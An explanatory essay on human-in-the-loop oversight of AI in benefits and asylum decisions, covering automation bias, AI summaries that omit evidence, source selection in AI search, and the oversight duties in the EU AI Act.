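# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI systems, and how people drop out of the loop in information work

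## What does "human in the loop" mean?

"Human in the loop" means that a person takes part in an automated process and can change its result. The phrase is older than modern AI. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 1965 report for NASA in which M.J. Pedelty divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Legislators, companies and armed forces now use the phrase mainly to assure people that an AI system may recommend but a person will decide. That assurance has become harder to assess because AI systems now also find, select and summarise the information the person uses to decide.

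Nevada's planned system for unemployment appeals is an example of this arrangement. Anyone who disputes a decision on unemployment benefits gets a hearing before a state employee called a referee, who then writes a ruling. The state has hired Google to automate much of that last step. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), software transcribes the Zoom hearing, an AI system compares the transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, and the referee receives a recommended decision to verify. The tool was still weeks from release in 2026, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. Officials expected it to produce a ruling in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours without AI. The referee's review would add ten to thirty minutes.

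Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reported that the tool can recommend that the state approve, deny or modify a claim. The loop is the path from the evidence to the ruling. Suppose the tool drafts a refusal. The referee is *in the loop* if the refusal takes effect only after she approves or corrects it. She would be *on the loop* if the tool issued refusals by itself while she watched and could step in. If nobody watched, people would be *out of the loop*. Nevada requires a signature, so its referees are in the loop.

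However, whether a person is in the loop depends on which process one means. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop for driving the car, which includes steering and choosing to switch the system on, but is on the loop for keeping speed and distance, because there the driver is watching a machine do it. Similarly, the referee is in the loop for the ruling. But before she sees a draft, the AI system goes through the case file, picks out what matters and searches for the applicable law, and in that smaller process she is on the loop at best.

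### Three lineages

The phrase "human in the loop" is confusing partly because of its history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces its current use to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, each of which gave the human a different job.

In aviation the human is an operator who mostly watches the automation and prevents harm when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem with this role in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is doing the job well. The operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. The European Data Protection Supervisor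 (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, reprints the passage in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human in the loop is the person who authorises force, a judgement that carries legal and moral responsibility. The most often quoted definitions come from *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do both with no human input.

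Even in this field, the boundaries between the categories have shifted. Human Rights Watch classes a weapon as fully autonomous, whatever its formal label, if supervision is so limited that the operator is effectively absent. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) points out that the US Defense Department's directive on such weapons has a separate term for human-supervised systems but also counts them as autonomous weapon systems. Commanders have also found keeping a human in the loop too slow. DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US Northern Command, telling a Senate committee in 2020 that the military had to move from "in" to "on" the loop to decide "at the speed of relevance".

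In machine learning, the human is closer to a teacher, who labels data or gives feedback on a model's outputs. Developers then use the labels and feedback for further training. These corrections affect the model's later outputs, and one careless label among many thousands usually does little damage.

Nevada's referee does all three jobs. She watches for the tool's failures, authorises each ruling and supplies feedback. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation promises in *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a state technology award, that referees' decisions will refine the AI. Missing an occasional mistake is tolerable when giving feedback, but wrongly signing a refusal costs somebody their income. If the agency trains the tool on signed rulings, a referee who signs a bad draft also trains the tool to produce more like it. Mitchell and colleagues warn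 of this kind of feedback loop and argue more broadly that AI agents weaken the people who oversee them.

### Presence and effective oversight

We can't tell from any of the three positions whether the person does any good there. DiNapoli complains that the term sets no threshold for human involvement, so a person who studies the file for an hour and a person who clicks "approve" are equally in the loop. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, fears that US policymakers will "confuse human presence with human judgment". The EDPS argues similarly that when a system only recommends, the decision is still in effect automated if the official accepts the recommendation mainly because a machine produced it. Some writers call this "quasi-automation".

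The Nevada figures show that a referee's signature is little guarantee that she checked the draft. The contract requires a 90 per cent success rate, meaning that state workers must judge nine rulings in ten to be correct. At that rate, a referee who signed every draft unread would let through one wrong ruling in ten, and her signatures would look the same as a careful colleague's. Referees also have a reason to hurry. Drafting takes five minutes and review takes ten to thirty, while the simplest appeals take a referee only ten minutes without the tool, so for those appeals the tool saves time only if she shortens the review.

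Oversight is effective when the overseer has the information, skill, time, authority and motive to notice an error and stop it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk, and argues that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

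*Causal power* is the ability to change the system or its effects. An observer lacks it, and so does someone with only "pseudo-options", such as a disconnected stop button. On paper, the referee has a lot of causal power. She can edit or reject the draft, and her decision carries unusual weight because a district court that later hears the case "cannot substitute its own judgment" for hers, according to a rule that *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) quotes. But people can't always use the power they formally have. The EDPS describes how Poland's employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories of support. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it.

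*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which intervention would help. The knowledge need not be perfect. A referee who held the hearing herself knows much more about the case than an official who sees only a summary. In tests on old appeals, the Nevada tool sometimes referred to the wrong law and sometimes failed to gather information from all the documents. The agency's director told The Nevada Independent that both faults had been fixed. If either came back, the referee could catch a wrong law by looking it up, but she would discover a missing document only by going through the file herself, and the tool was bought to save her that work.

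Sterz and colleagues use *self-control* to mean the capacity to choose a course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion and boredom both undermine it. In their example of boredom, a person oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, and so little happens that the person's mind wanders. A referee with a steady supply of plausible drafts is in a similar position. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* also reports scholars' worry that Nevada's staff will feel pressure to approve AI decisions in haste.

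The last condition is *fitting intentions*, meaning that the overseer has to want to reduce the risk. It would be unfair to doubt the referees' good faith, but incentives can weaken good intentions. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. But performance targets rewarded volume, and the EDPS reports that many employees processed notices without proper review. Nevada's award entry gives the most prominence to speed, with decision times "reduced by up to 75%", a claim that is hard to reconcile with the tool still being unreleased a year later. Extra work can also discourage people from intervening. Sterz and colleagues note that people may let an output stand if overriding it means filing a report. According to *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk*, a Nevada referee can approve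 a draft with just a signature, but editing it sends feedback for the agency to investigate.

So the referee easily meets the condition of formal power, and probably the one about knowledge, since she knows the hearing. Whether she meets the others depends on caseloads, targets and managers, and a policy of keeping a human in the loop determines none of these. I think the four conditions are useful mainly because they turn a yes-or-no question about presence into several questions that an agency can investigate. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient" in a given setting.

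Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together also make a person morally responsible for the outcome. Someone who lacks them is a poor safeguard, and is hard to blame for a bad ruling even if she signed it. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to its crash than participants who had such a choice, which is consistent with this argument. The finding is about how participants felt, and doesn't show whether having a meaningful choice would have helped them catch more errors.

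### Scepticism, verification and reliance

Suppose the conditions are fairly good and the draft refusal contains a mistake. Whether the referee stops it depends on three things that people tend to lump together when they talk about "trusting AI". *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle plausible but false AI answers, distinguishes them. *Scepticism* is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. *Verification* is comparing the answer with at least one other source. *Reliance* is letting the answer affect one's decision.

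A person can doubt an answer, not verify it, and still rely on it. The referee reads the draft and thinks that the section number looks odd. She could open the statute, but six more files are waiting and the tool has usually been right, so she signs, and the result for the claimant is the same as if she had never doubted it.

She might also open the statute and misread it, which is why Blanchard and colleagues distinguish attempted from successful verification. Or she might reject the draft on a hunch, without checking anything. Rejecting a correct output is called *underreliance*, and accepting a wrong one is called *overreliance*.

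The distinction matters because a remedy can change one of the three without changing the others. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Spearing and colleagues (2025) in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced their reasoning as much as before. An organisation that measured only attitudes would have judged the warning a success. Nearly every study in the review measures reliance, but few measure scepticism directly. When people accept a wrong answer, it is therefore often unclear whether they never doubted it, doubted it but did not check, or checked and missed the error.

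### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion over other evidence, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Sterz and colleagues quote an older description, in which people use the machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that they rely on the output instead of carefully finding and weighing the information themselves.

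Human-factors researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds, and the faults found in Nevada's tests could lead to both. An error of *commission* is acting on a wrong suggestion despite contrary evidence. For example, a referee might sign a refusal that rests on the wrong law when the right one is a few clicks away. An error of *omission* is failing to act because the system gave no alert. The tool might miss a letter in the file explaining why the claimant left her job, and the referee might never consider it because the draft doesn't mention it. Errors of omission are harder to catch by reading the draft closely, because nothing in it is visibly wrong.

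Good performance makes the bias more likely. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses software to match the health conditions that benefit claimants enter with a standard list. The version in use until 2024 got only 35 per cent of matches right, and staff had to correct the rest, according to The Independent's *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits*. Anyone who works with such a tool for a week will learn to check its output. The department now reports that 87 per cent of matches are right, close to the rate in Nevada's contract. If errors fall at random, a referee whose tool is right nine times in ten has about a one-in-three chance of seeing ten good drafts in a row. Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system is reliable, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, they may develop what the psychologists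 Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

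## How does overseeing a decision differ from overseeing the information behind it?

The referee in Nevada can reject any draft she disagrees with, but her control starts only after software has gone through the file.

A standard human-factors model, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), divides the work that people and machines share into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from none to full automation. So a system may collect and analyse all the information while a person makes and carries out every decision. That person is in the loop but has no control over how the information is collected or analysed.

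Britain's Home Office, the interior ministry, comes close to this arrangement in asylum cases. One AI tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in the applicant's country, so it acquires and analyses information. Another, Asylum Case Summarisation, condenses the transcript of the applicant's interview, which can be fifty pages or longer. A caseworker then decides the claim. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes both tools as following the "human in the loop" principle, because caseworkers cannot use either one by itself to decide a claim. The minister responsible, quoted in Government Transformation's *Second AI tool for asylum caseworkers to be rolled out this month*, said that AI helps caseworkers "analyse data" but does not make the decisions. In the four-stage model, he was promising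 human control of the third stage, decision, while describing automation of the second, analysis.

The department does not hand the information stages over completely. *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament by the same minister (Norris, 2026), says that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. But in the pilot, caseworkers with the summaries got through transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32 per cent. Some of this saving is harmless, since users described the summary as a refresher on the case. Still, an instruction to read everything is in tension with a tool whose main benefit is quicker reading, and caseworkers control the analysis only to the extent that they follow the instruction.

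Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people operate complex systems, agree with Kaber that models like the four-stage model may not describe how operators really behave. Wickens (2017) replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying or elaborating the model can address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. This dispute matters a good deal for predicting how well people will perform, but less for the simpler task of locating the point at which a person has control.

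### Two kinds of checking

*Oversight of decisions* means checking what a system recommends or does and overriding it where needed. *Oversight of information sources* means checking which sources a system used, what it left out, and whether its answer accurately reflects the sources it used. These are separate tasks, though one official may do both in the same half hour.

| | Oversight of decisions | Oversight of information sources |
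|---|---|---|
| What the overseer inspects | The recommendation and the reasons for it | The original documents, set against the summary |
| When | Just before the decision takes effect | During the search, or later by going back to the documents |
| Standard | The law, policy or professional judgement | Whether a reader of the whole file would get the same picture |
| Power to correct | Approve, change or reject | Open a source, add one, search again, or have the tool changed |
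| Errors in view | A wrong rule, weak reasoning, an unfair result | A missing document, a misreading, a skewed emphasis, a bad citation |

Timing makes a decision easier to oversee than the information behind it. Organisations can require a signature before a ruling takes effect, and most do. Software selects the information in seconds, without pausing for anyone to object, so the overseer has to reconstruct the selection afterwards.

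A decision also comes with a standard. A referee can check a draft decision against the statute, which defines when someone who resigned from a job may still receive benefits. There is no statutory standard for what a one-page summary of a long file must contain. The necessary contents depend on the decision the summary serves. For example, a doctor's letter that is irrelevant to the amount of a benefit may settle whether the claimant gets one at all. To apply even this loose standard, the overseer has to know what is in the file.

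People overseeing information also have less power to correct it. A caseworker who disagrees with a recommendation can replace it with her own decision. If she distrusts a summary, reading the originals solves the problem for that case, but she usually can't change how the tool searches or what it treats as important. Home Office caseworkers can report faults to a dedicated inbox, but must wait for someone else to fix them.

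### How a summary can mislead

An overseer who checks the sources has several things to check, and a summary can pass one check and fail another.

*Selection* is the choice of sources. Nevada's tool had a selection fault when it failed to gather information from all the documents. A tool's design can also limit its sources. Asylum Policy Search draws on two series of Home Office documents about countries of origin, so even a perfect answer contains only what the department has put in them. Some caseworkers in the pilot wanted it to cover more sources.

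*Omission* occurs when the system leaves out material from sources it did read. Every summary leaves out most of its source material, and an omission is harmful when the missing information would have changed the decision. Three barristers who examined the asylum tools for campaigners at the Open Rights Group warn that the tools may "filter out" crucial information, according to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*. They point out that both tools write new text, whereas an index would only direct the caseworker to the existing text.

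*Weighting* is the emphasis each source receives, and it matters most when the sources disagree. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites research in which models summarising conflicting scientific evidence drifted towards a consensus that did not exist. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, measured a similar effect on 245 news stories whose sources contradicted each other, for example on a number or a date. An ordinary language model, asked for a summary with citations, presented both sides of only 18 per cent of the contradictions. It typically gave a single figure as if the sources agreed. A system Guan built to detect contradictions presented both sides of 61 per cent.

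The remaining two properties, faithfulness and provenance, are easy to confuse. A summary is *faithful* if its sources support what it says, and it has good *provenance* if the reader can trace each statement to the passage it came from. Guan's system guarantees provenance but not faithfulness. It breaks every document into single claims and copies out the exact words behind each one. Ordinary text matching, with no AI judgement, then finds those words in the document and records their position. The system merges equivalent claims from different documents and writes the summary from the merged claims, ending every sentence with a marker that leads back to the recorded passages. It deletes any sentence without a valid marker, so the reader can trace every sentence that remains. But the model may still have misread a passage or replaced "he" with the wrong person's name. When human annotators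 checked 255 of the system's claims, they judged 89 per cent fully supported. The rest also had working citations, but the cited passages did not fully support them.

Provenance is still worth having, mostly because it saves time. Guan's annotators needed 31 seconds to check a claim when the summary cited whole documents, 14 seconds when an older system cited short passages, and 9 seconds with the new system. These are one researcher's results for his own system, on English-language news, and the system costs about eight times as much to run as a single request to a model. But it is plausible that provenance saves time, and the Home Office pilot supports this. Its case summaries were designed without references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple, and some caseworkers said that they saved little time as a result.

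Citations make it faster to check what a summary includes, but they don't help a reader notice a document it leaves out, because no sentence in the summary cites that document.

### A file of twenty documents

In a made-up case, a caseworker has to decide whether a woman who resigned from a warehouse job can receive unemployment benefit. Nineteen of the twenty documents in her file, including the resignation letter, the payslips and the employer's statement, fit a refusal, because she left while there was still work for her. The other is a letter from her doctor, who had told her to stop lifting heavy loads. The rules here allow benefits to people who leave for medical reasons. An AI tool summarises the file, leaves out the doctor's letter and recommends a refusal.

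Every sentence in the summary is true, the citations work, and the refusal follows from the facts given. But the summary leaves out the letter, which was the only thing in the file that made the case look difficult, and the omission makes it more convincing. A caseworker who reviews the decision will find it sound, and she will be right based on what she knows. A second signature from a colleague who reads the same page won't help, because neither of them can discover the mistake without opening a source.

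The caseworker also has to check the right documents. Suppose the summary cites twelve of the twenty documents. If she opens all twelve, she will confirm every statement but not find the letter. If she opens five documents at random from the whole file, she has a one-in-four chance of finding it. If the software lists the eight documents that the summary does not cite, she is certain to find it by opening those. To check for omissions, she has to start from the file rather than the summary's citations and look for what the summary leaves out.

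How many such errors an organisation stops depends on how often people check and how good the checks are. The *catch rate* is the share of errors stopped by review. It equals the share of outputs that people check, *q*, multiplied by the chance that a check finds the error, *d*:

catch rate = *q* × *d*

If caseworkers check 10 per cent of summaries against the file, and each check finds 80 per cent of errors like the missing letter, they catch 8 in 100 such errors (0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08). Perfect checks would raise that only to 10 in 100. Checking half of the summaries with the same skill would raise it to 40.

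The formula also shows how an organisation can review every decision without catching any errors. The caseworker signs every refusal, so *q* is 100 per cent for the review of decisions. But if she reads only the summary, *d* for the missing letter is zero, and so is the catch rate. A figure for *d* therefore means little without a description of the check and the kind of error. Eighty per cent is generous for an omission, because a caseworker who picked documents at random would have to open sixteen of the twenty to reach it.

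The arithmetic also assumes that faulty summaries are as likely to be checked as sound ones. If caseworkers check whatever looks odd, they will do better than 8 in 100 on garbled summaries and worse on smooth ones like this.

The Home Office pilot gives some idea of how common faults are. Technical specialists reviewed every case summary before caseworkers saw it and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The department then compared samples of decisions made with and without the tool and found similar quality in both. This is mildly reassuring about the summaries that passed review, but it doesn't show how caseworkers would have handled the faulty ones, which the specialists had already removed.

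A member of Parliament later asked how the department would keep faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers once the tool was in use. Norris cited the duty to read all the evidence, regular quality checks on interviews and decisions, and arrangements for feedback. He did not mention a specialist review of every summary. For example, if 9 per cent of summaries were still faulty and caseworkers caught 8 per cent of those, they would notice about seven of the 90 faulty summaries in every thousand. They would notice far more if they read the whole transcript, and many of the faults would make no difference to the decision.

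### When there is no file to go back to

The caseworker at least knows that her file holds twenty documents, but someone who asks a search engine a question has no complete list of sources to compare the answer with, and a different engine might have used different pages.

*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared five systems on 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google, 1,000 on each of eleven topics. Three of the systems search the web and write an answer: Google's AI Overviews, the search service Perplexity combined with a Grok model, and Search GPT, the paper's name for OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini with a web search tool. The other two, included for comparison, were the same OpenAI model without search and Google's ordinary list of links.

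For each system that cites sources, the researchers listed the hundred web domains it cited most. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of domains on both divided by the number on at least one. Search GPT's list overlapped 25 per cent with that of Google's ordinary results and 24 per cent with that of AI Overviews. Two lists with a 25 per cent overlap share 40 of their hundred domains, so the difference is less drastic than the percentage suggests. The two Google products' lists overlapped 68 per cent, which is about 81 shared domains.

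The mix of sources differed as well. Social media and forums supplied 13.4 per cent of the domains in Google's ordinary results, but 0.1 per cent of those that Search GPT cited. Encyclopedias and other reference works made up 27.3 per cent of Search GPT's citations, compared with 11 per cent for ordinary Google results. Neither mix is obviously better. Most people would prefer an encyclopedia for a historical date, but they might prefer a forum to find out why a washing machine keeps stopping. This selection is a problem for an overseer because it happens without being disclosed.

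Huang and colleagues also examined how much each cited source contributed to the answer. They broke the answers to 1,100 questions per system into single facts, downloaded the cited pages, and used a language model to estimate how likely each page was to support each fact. Pages that contributed more to the answer scored higher. In AI Overviews, social media and forum pages scored 22 percentage points below the average source cited for the same question. Pages with a negative tone scored 14 points below, while Wikipedia scored 5 points above. In Search GPT, the tone of a page made no significant difference, Wikipedia scored about 3 points above average, and government sites scored 4 points below. Because some cited pages contribute little, a reference list can make an answer look more broadly based than it is.

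A low score does not prove unfairness, since the page may have been redundant or poor. The scoring method also favours long pages, which have more passages that might match a fact. Short pages scored 13 to 18 points below average in the main analysis, but averaging over all of a page's passages instead of taking the best match removed most of that gap. Wikipedia articles tend to be long and forum posts short, so this bias may also exaggerate the difference between their scores.

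Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were 40 per cent rarer in Search GPT's answers than in those of the same model without search, and 60 per cent rarer in AI Overviews. Huang and colleagues suspect that the systems sound surer than their sources warrant, but they could not confirm this because they compared the answers with another model's answers, not with the wording of the sources. Perplexity used nearly as many tentative words as the model without search.

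The exact percentages will soon be out of date. GPT-4o-mini was already an old model in 2026, the questions go back to about 2018, and the Google searches all came from one location in Illinois. The difficulty will last longer. A reader who opened every cited page, which few do, could work out how the answer had weighted those pages but would learn nothing about the pages the system passed over.

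### The objection from clerks, editors and search rankings

People have long let others choose their information. Ministers decide from briefs that civil servants write, judges rely on clerks, newspaper readers rely on editors, and internet users have relied on search rankings for more than two decades. If nobody expects a minister to check the sources behind a brief, it seems unfair to expect a caseworker to check the sources behind an AI summary.

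Much of this is right. Nobody could work without second-hand information, and clerks leave things out too, sometimes on purpose. A clerk who had to condense fifty-page transcripts all week might well produce more than one faulty summary in eleven. The Home Office evaluation doesn't compare AI summaries with summaries written by people, so it can't show which are more often faulty. The case for treating AI summaries differently has to rest on something other than their error rate, most likely whether anyone can trace an omission, who is responsible for it, and how many people it affects.

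A caseworker can ask a clerk why the doctor's letter is missing, and the clerk may remember. A language model can also generate a reason when asked, but that reason may not match what led to the omission. A search ranking comes with no better explanation, but the other results stay on the page, usually nine or ten, whereas Search GPT typically cited three sources. Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, argues that a page of links prompts people to compare sources and that a single answer hides disagreement from them. Her article is an opinion piece without measurements, and it may overestimate how much people who use search engines compare sources.

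AI tools could make their work easier to trace than clerks do. In another written answer of April 2026, also titled *Asylum*, Norris says that the department logs every question put to the tool and can audit the logs. Guan's system stores the passages behind every sentence, and a buyer could ask for a record of every document that a tool read but did not use. No clerk keeps such detailed records. What an AI tool records depends on what the buyer orders, and the Home Office chose to do without references in its pilot.

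Accountability is harder to arrange when an AI tool prepares the information than when a person does. A clerk has a name and a supervisor, and an editor prints corrections. A faulty asylum summary involves an OpenAI model, the department, the caseworker who signed, and the contractor Methods Analytics, which Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment* names as the department's partner in developing the tools. The caseworker is the easiest to blame but had no say in what the tool left out. The applicant would be the best person to spot a gap in a summary of her own interview, but EIN reports that applicants do not see the summaries. Applicants rarely see a clerk's notes either, so showing them the summaries would improve on the older arrangement.

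The clearest difference between an AI search tool and a clerk is how many people receive the same selection of documents. A careless clerk affects only her own cases, and a colleague with different habits has a fair chance of noticing what she missed. Asylum Policy Search is available to all the country's asylum decision-makers. If it tends to pass over a certain kind of document, it does so in every office, and a supervisor who checks a case with the same tool is likely to miss the same document. Search engines have had this reach for years, so it doesn't set the tool apart from them.

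One advantage of shared faults is that they recur. If caseworkers check independently and each has an 8 per cent chance of catching the same omission, there is about a 98 per cent chance that at least one of them will catch it in fifty cases. One repair can then fix it for everyone, but only if the caseworker who catches it reports it as well as correcting her own case. By the end of the fifty cases, about 46 of the 50 people will have had a decision that ignored their evidence.

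## What do laws require of the human overseer, and do they reach information sources?

Most offices would say that the caseworker who signed a refusal without seeing the doctor's letter had done her job. Whether she had met the legal requirements depends on which law applies. The European Union's AI Act sets duties according to an AI system's purpose, while duties under data protection law depend on the decision and how much of it a person really made. Her case is a good test of both laws because everything she saw was correct, but the letter was missing.

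### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in 2024 and reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as tools that help public authorities assess who is eligible for benefits. Article 14 covers human oversight of these systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page of its online guide to the Act, gives the wording as consolidated at 27 July 2026, when a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect. Most of the article's duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses it.

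Under paragraph 1, the provider must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The purpose of this oversight, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen. Officials signing drafts unread is arguably such misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

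Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

These abilities cover much of the knowledge and power that effective oversight needs, but not the time or motive. A referee in Nevada's position, with six more files waiting, could have all five abilities and still sign a bad draft. The item on automation bias is also weaker than it looks, because people can be aware of a bias and still act on it. The warning in the experiment by Spearing and colleagues had much the same weakness.

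The same item singles out systems that provide "information or recommendations" for human decisions, so the legislators clearly saw that the trouble can start before the decision. But the five abilities concern the system and its output, not the documents behind the output. The caseworker could know the tool's general limits, read its summary correctly and have full authority to reject it, and she would still not have the letter. On a generous reading, leaving out documents is one of the tool's "limitations", and the provider has to enable her to understand that. An obvious way to do so would be to list the documents that the summary doesn't cite, though Article 14 doesn't require such a list.

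Paragraph 5 is stricter and covers only remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If each person missed one false match in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one in twenty-five. Two people looking at the same blurred image may well make the same mistake, so the real gain is probably smaller. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and a false match in these fields can do a great deal of harm.

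### The deployer's duties and the postponed dates

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for the organisation that uses the system. The organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system as the provider instructs, and if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

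"Support" might include a manageable caseload, but the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. In *Better together?*, a legal study of oversight and fairness in the Act, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) list among the Act's gaps the lack of organisational provisions and of any rule on how long oversight should last. Naming an overseer also does not show that she is equipped for the job. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough.

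The rule in Article 26 that comes closest to covering information sources requires a deployer that controls the input data to ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. An office that scanned only half of a claimant's file would probably break this rule. But in the case of the missing letter, the office gave the tool all twenty documents, and the tool dropped one. The logs could help someone reconstruct the mistake if they show which documents the summary drew on.

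The high-risk duties do not bind anyone yet, because the Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include benefits, employment, migration and justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The recitals of the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attribute the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

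A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A benefits office that installed a summarising and drafting tool in November 2027 and left its design alone could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied. A private employer with an unchanged recruitment tool might never have to comply.

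### Where informing ends and deciding begins

A vendor can't avoid the high-risk category by promising that a person will make the final decision. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* reports the Commission's view that human involvement doesn't affect classification, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. A system can fall outside the category if it plays a smaller role in the decision.

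Under the exemption in Article 6(3), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human assessment, or perform a preparatory task for an assessment. The provider judges whether its own system qualifies and must document its reasons before selling the system.

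A listed system that performs *profiling*, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour, is always high-risk. The European Commission's example is police software that estimates how much danger a possible victim of domestic violence is in. Software that predicts whether a claimant is likely to commit fraud would also be performing profiling. Software that condenses her letters probably would not be, although the difference becomes hard to see once a summary comments on how credible or how ill she is.

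The Act deals most directly with information work in its treatment of courts. Annex III lists systems meant to help judges decide particular cases, including by "researching and interpreting facts and the law", in the wording Springlex reproduces. The explanatory *Recital 61* gives the risk of bias, error and opacity as the reason for the listing. On this reading, the Act treats research for a judge as risky enough to regulate even though the judge still decides the case.

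The European Commission's draft guidelines give the detail. They were due by February 2026 and were open for consultation until 23 July, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The following examples come from its *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

| Tool for a court | Draft classification | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment from the facts, submissions and case law | High-risk | Interprets the facts and applies the law |
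| Analyses the facts of a case to pick out precedents, and suggests how they apply | High-risk | Influences the decision |
| Extracts facts from claims and groups similar claims, and does nothing else | May be exempt | Preparatory task |
| Searches published case law in everyday language and summarises the results | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Compares a judge's finished draft with the file and flags factual questions it does not address | Exempt | Improves completed human work |
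| Builds a chronology from the evidence and finds passages in it | Not covered | Organises material without evaluating it |
| Transcribes hearings | Not covered | Technical recording |

The chronology is the most doubtful entry. To build one, software has to select the events that matter and the documents that record them. If it leaves out the doctor's letter, the judge sees a claimant who resigned for no recorded reason. The Commission accepts that transcription might be classified differently if an AI system also summarised the transcript or selected the key arguments. If selecting arguments could count as assisting the judge's interpretation, it is hard to see why selecting events would not.

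There is a case for keeping the high-risk category narrow, though, because courts might keep using worse search tools if every such tool were classed as high-risk. In court, the claimant's lawyer is likely to mention a letter that the chronology omits, but a benefits claimant often has no lawyer, and a caseworker decides from the file. The exemption for software that compares a finished draft with the file is sensible, since such software could find an omission that the caseworker missed.

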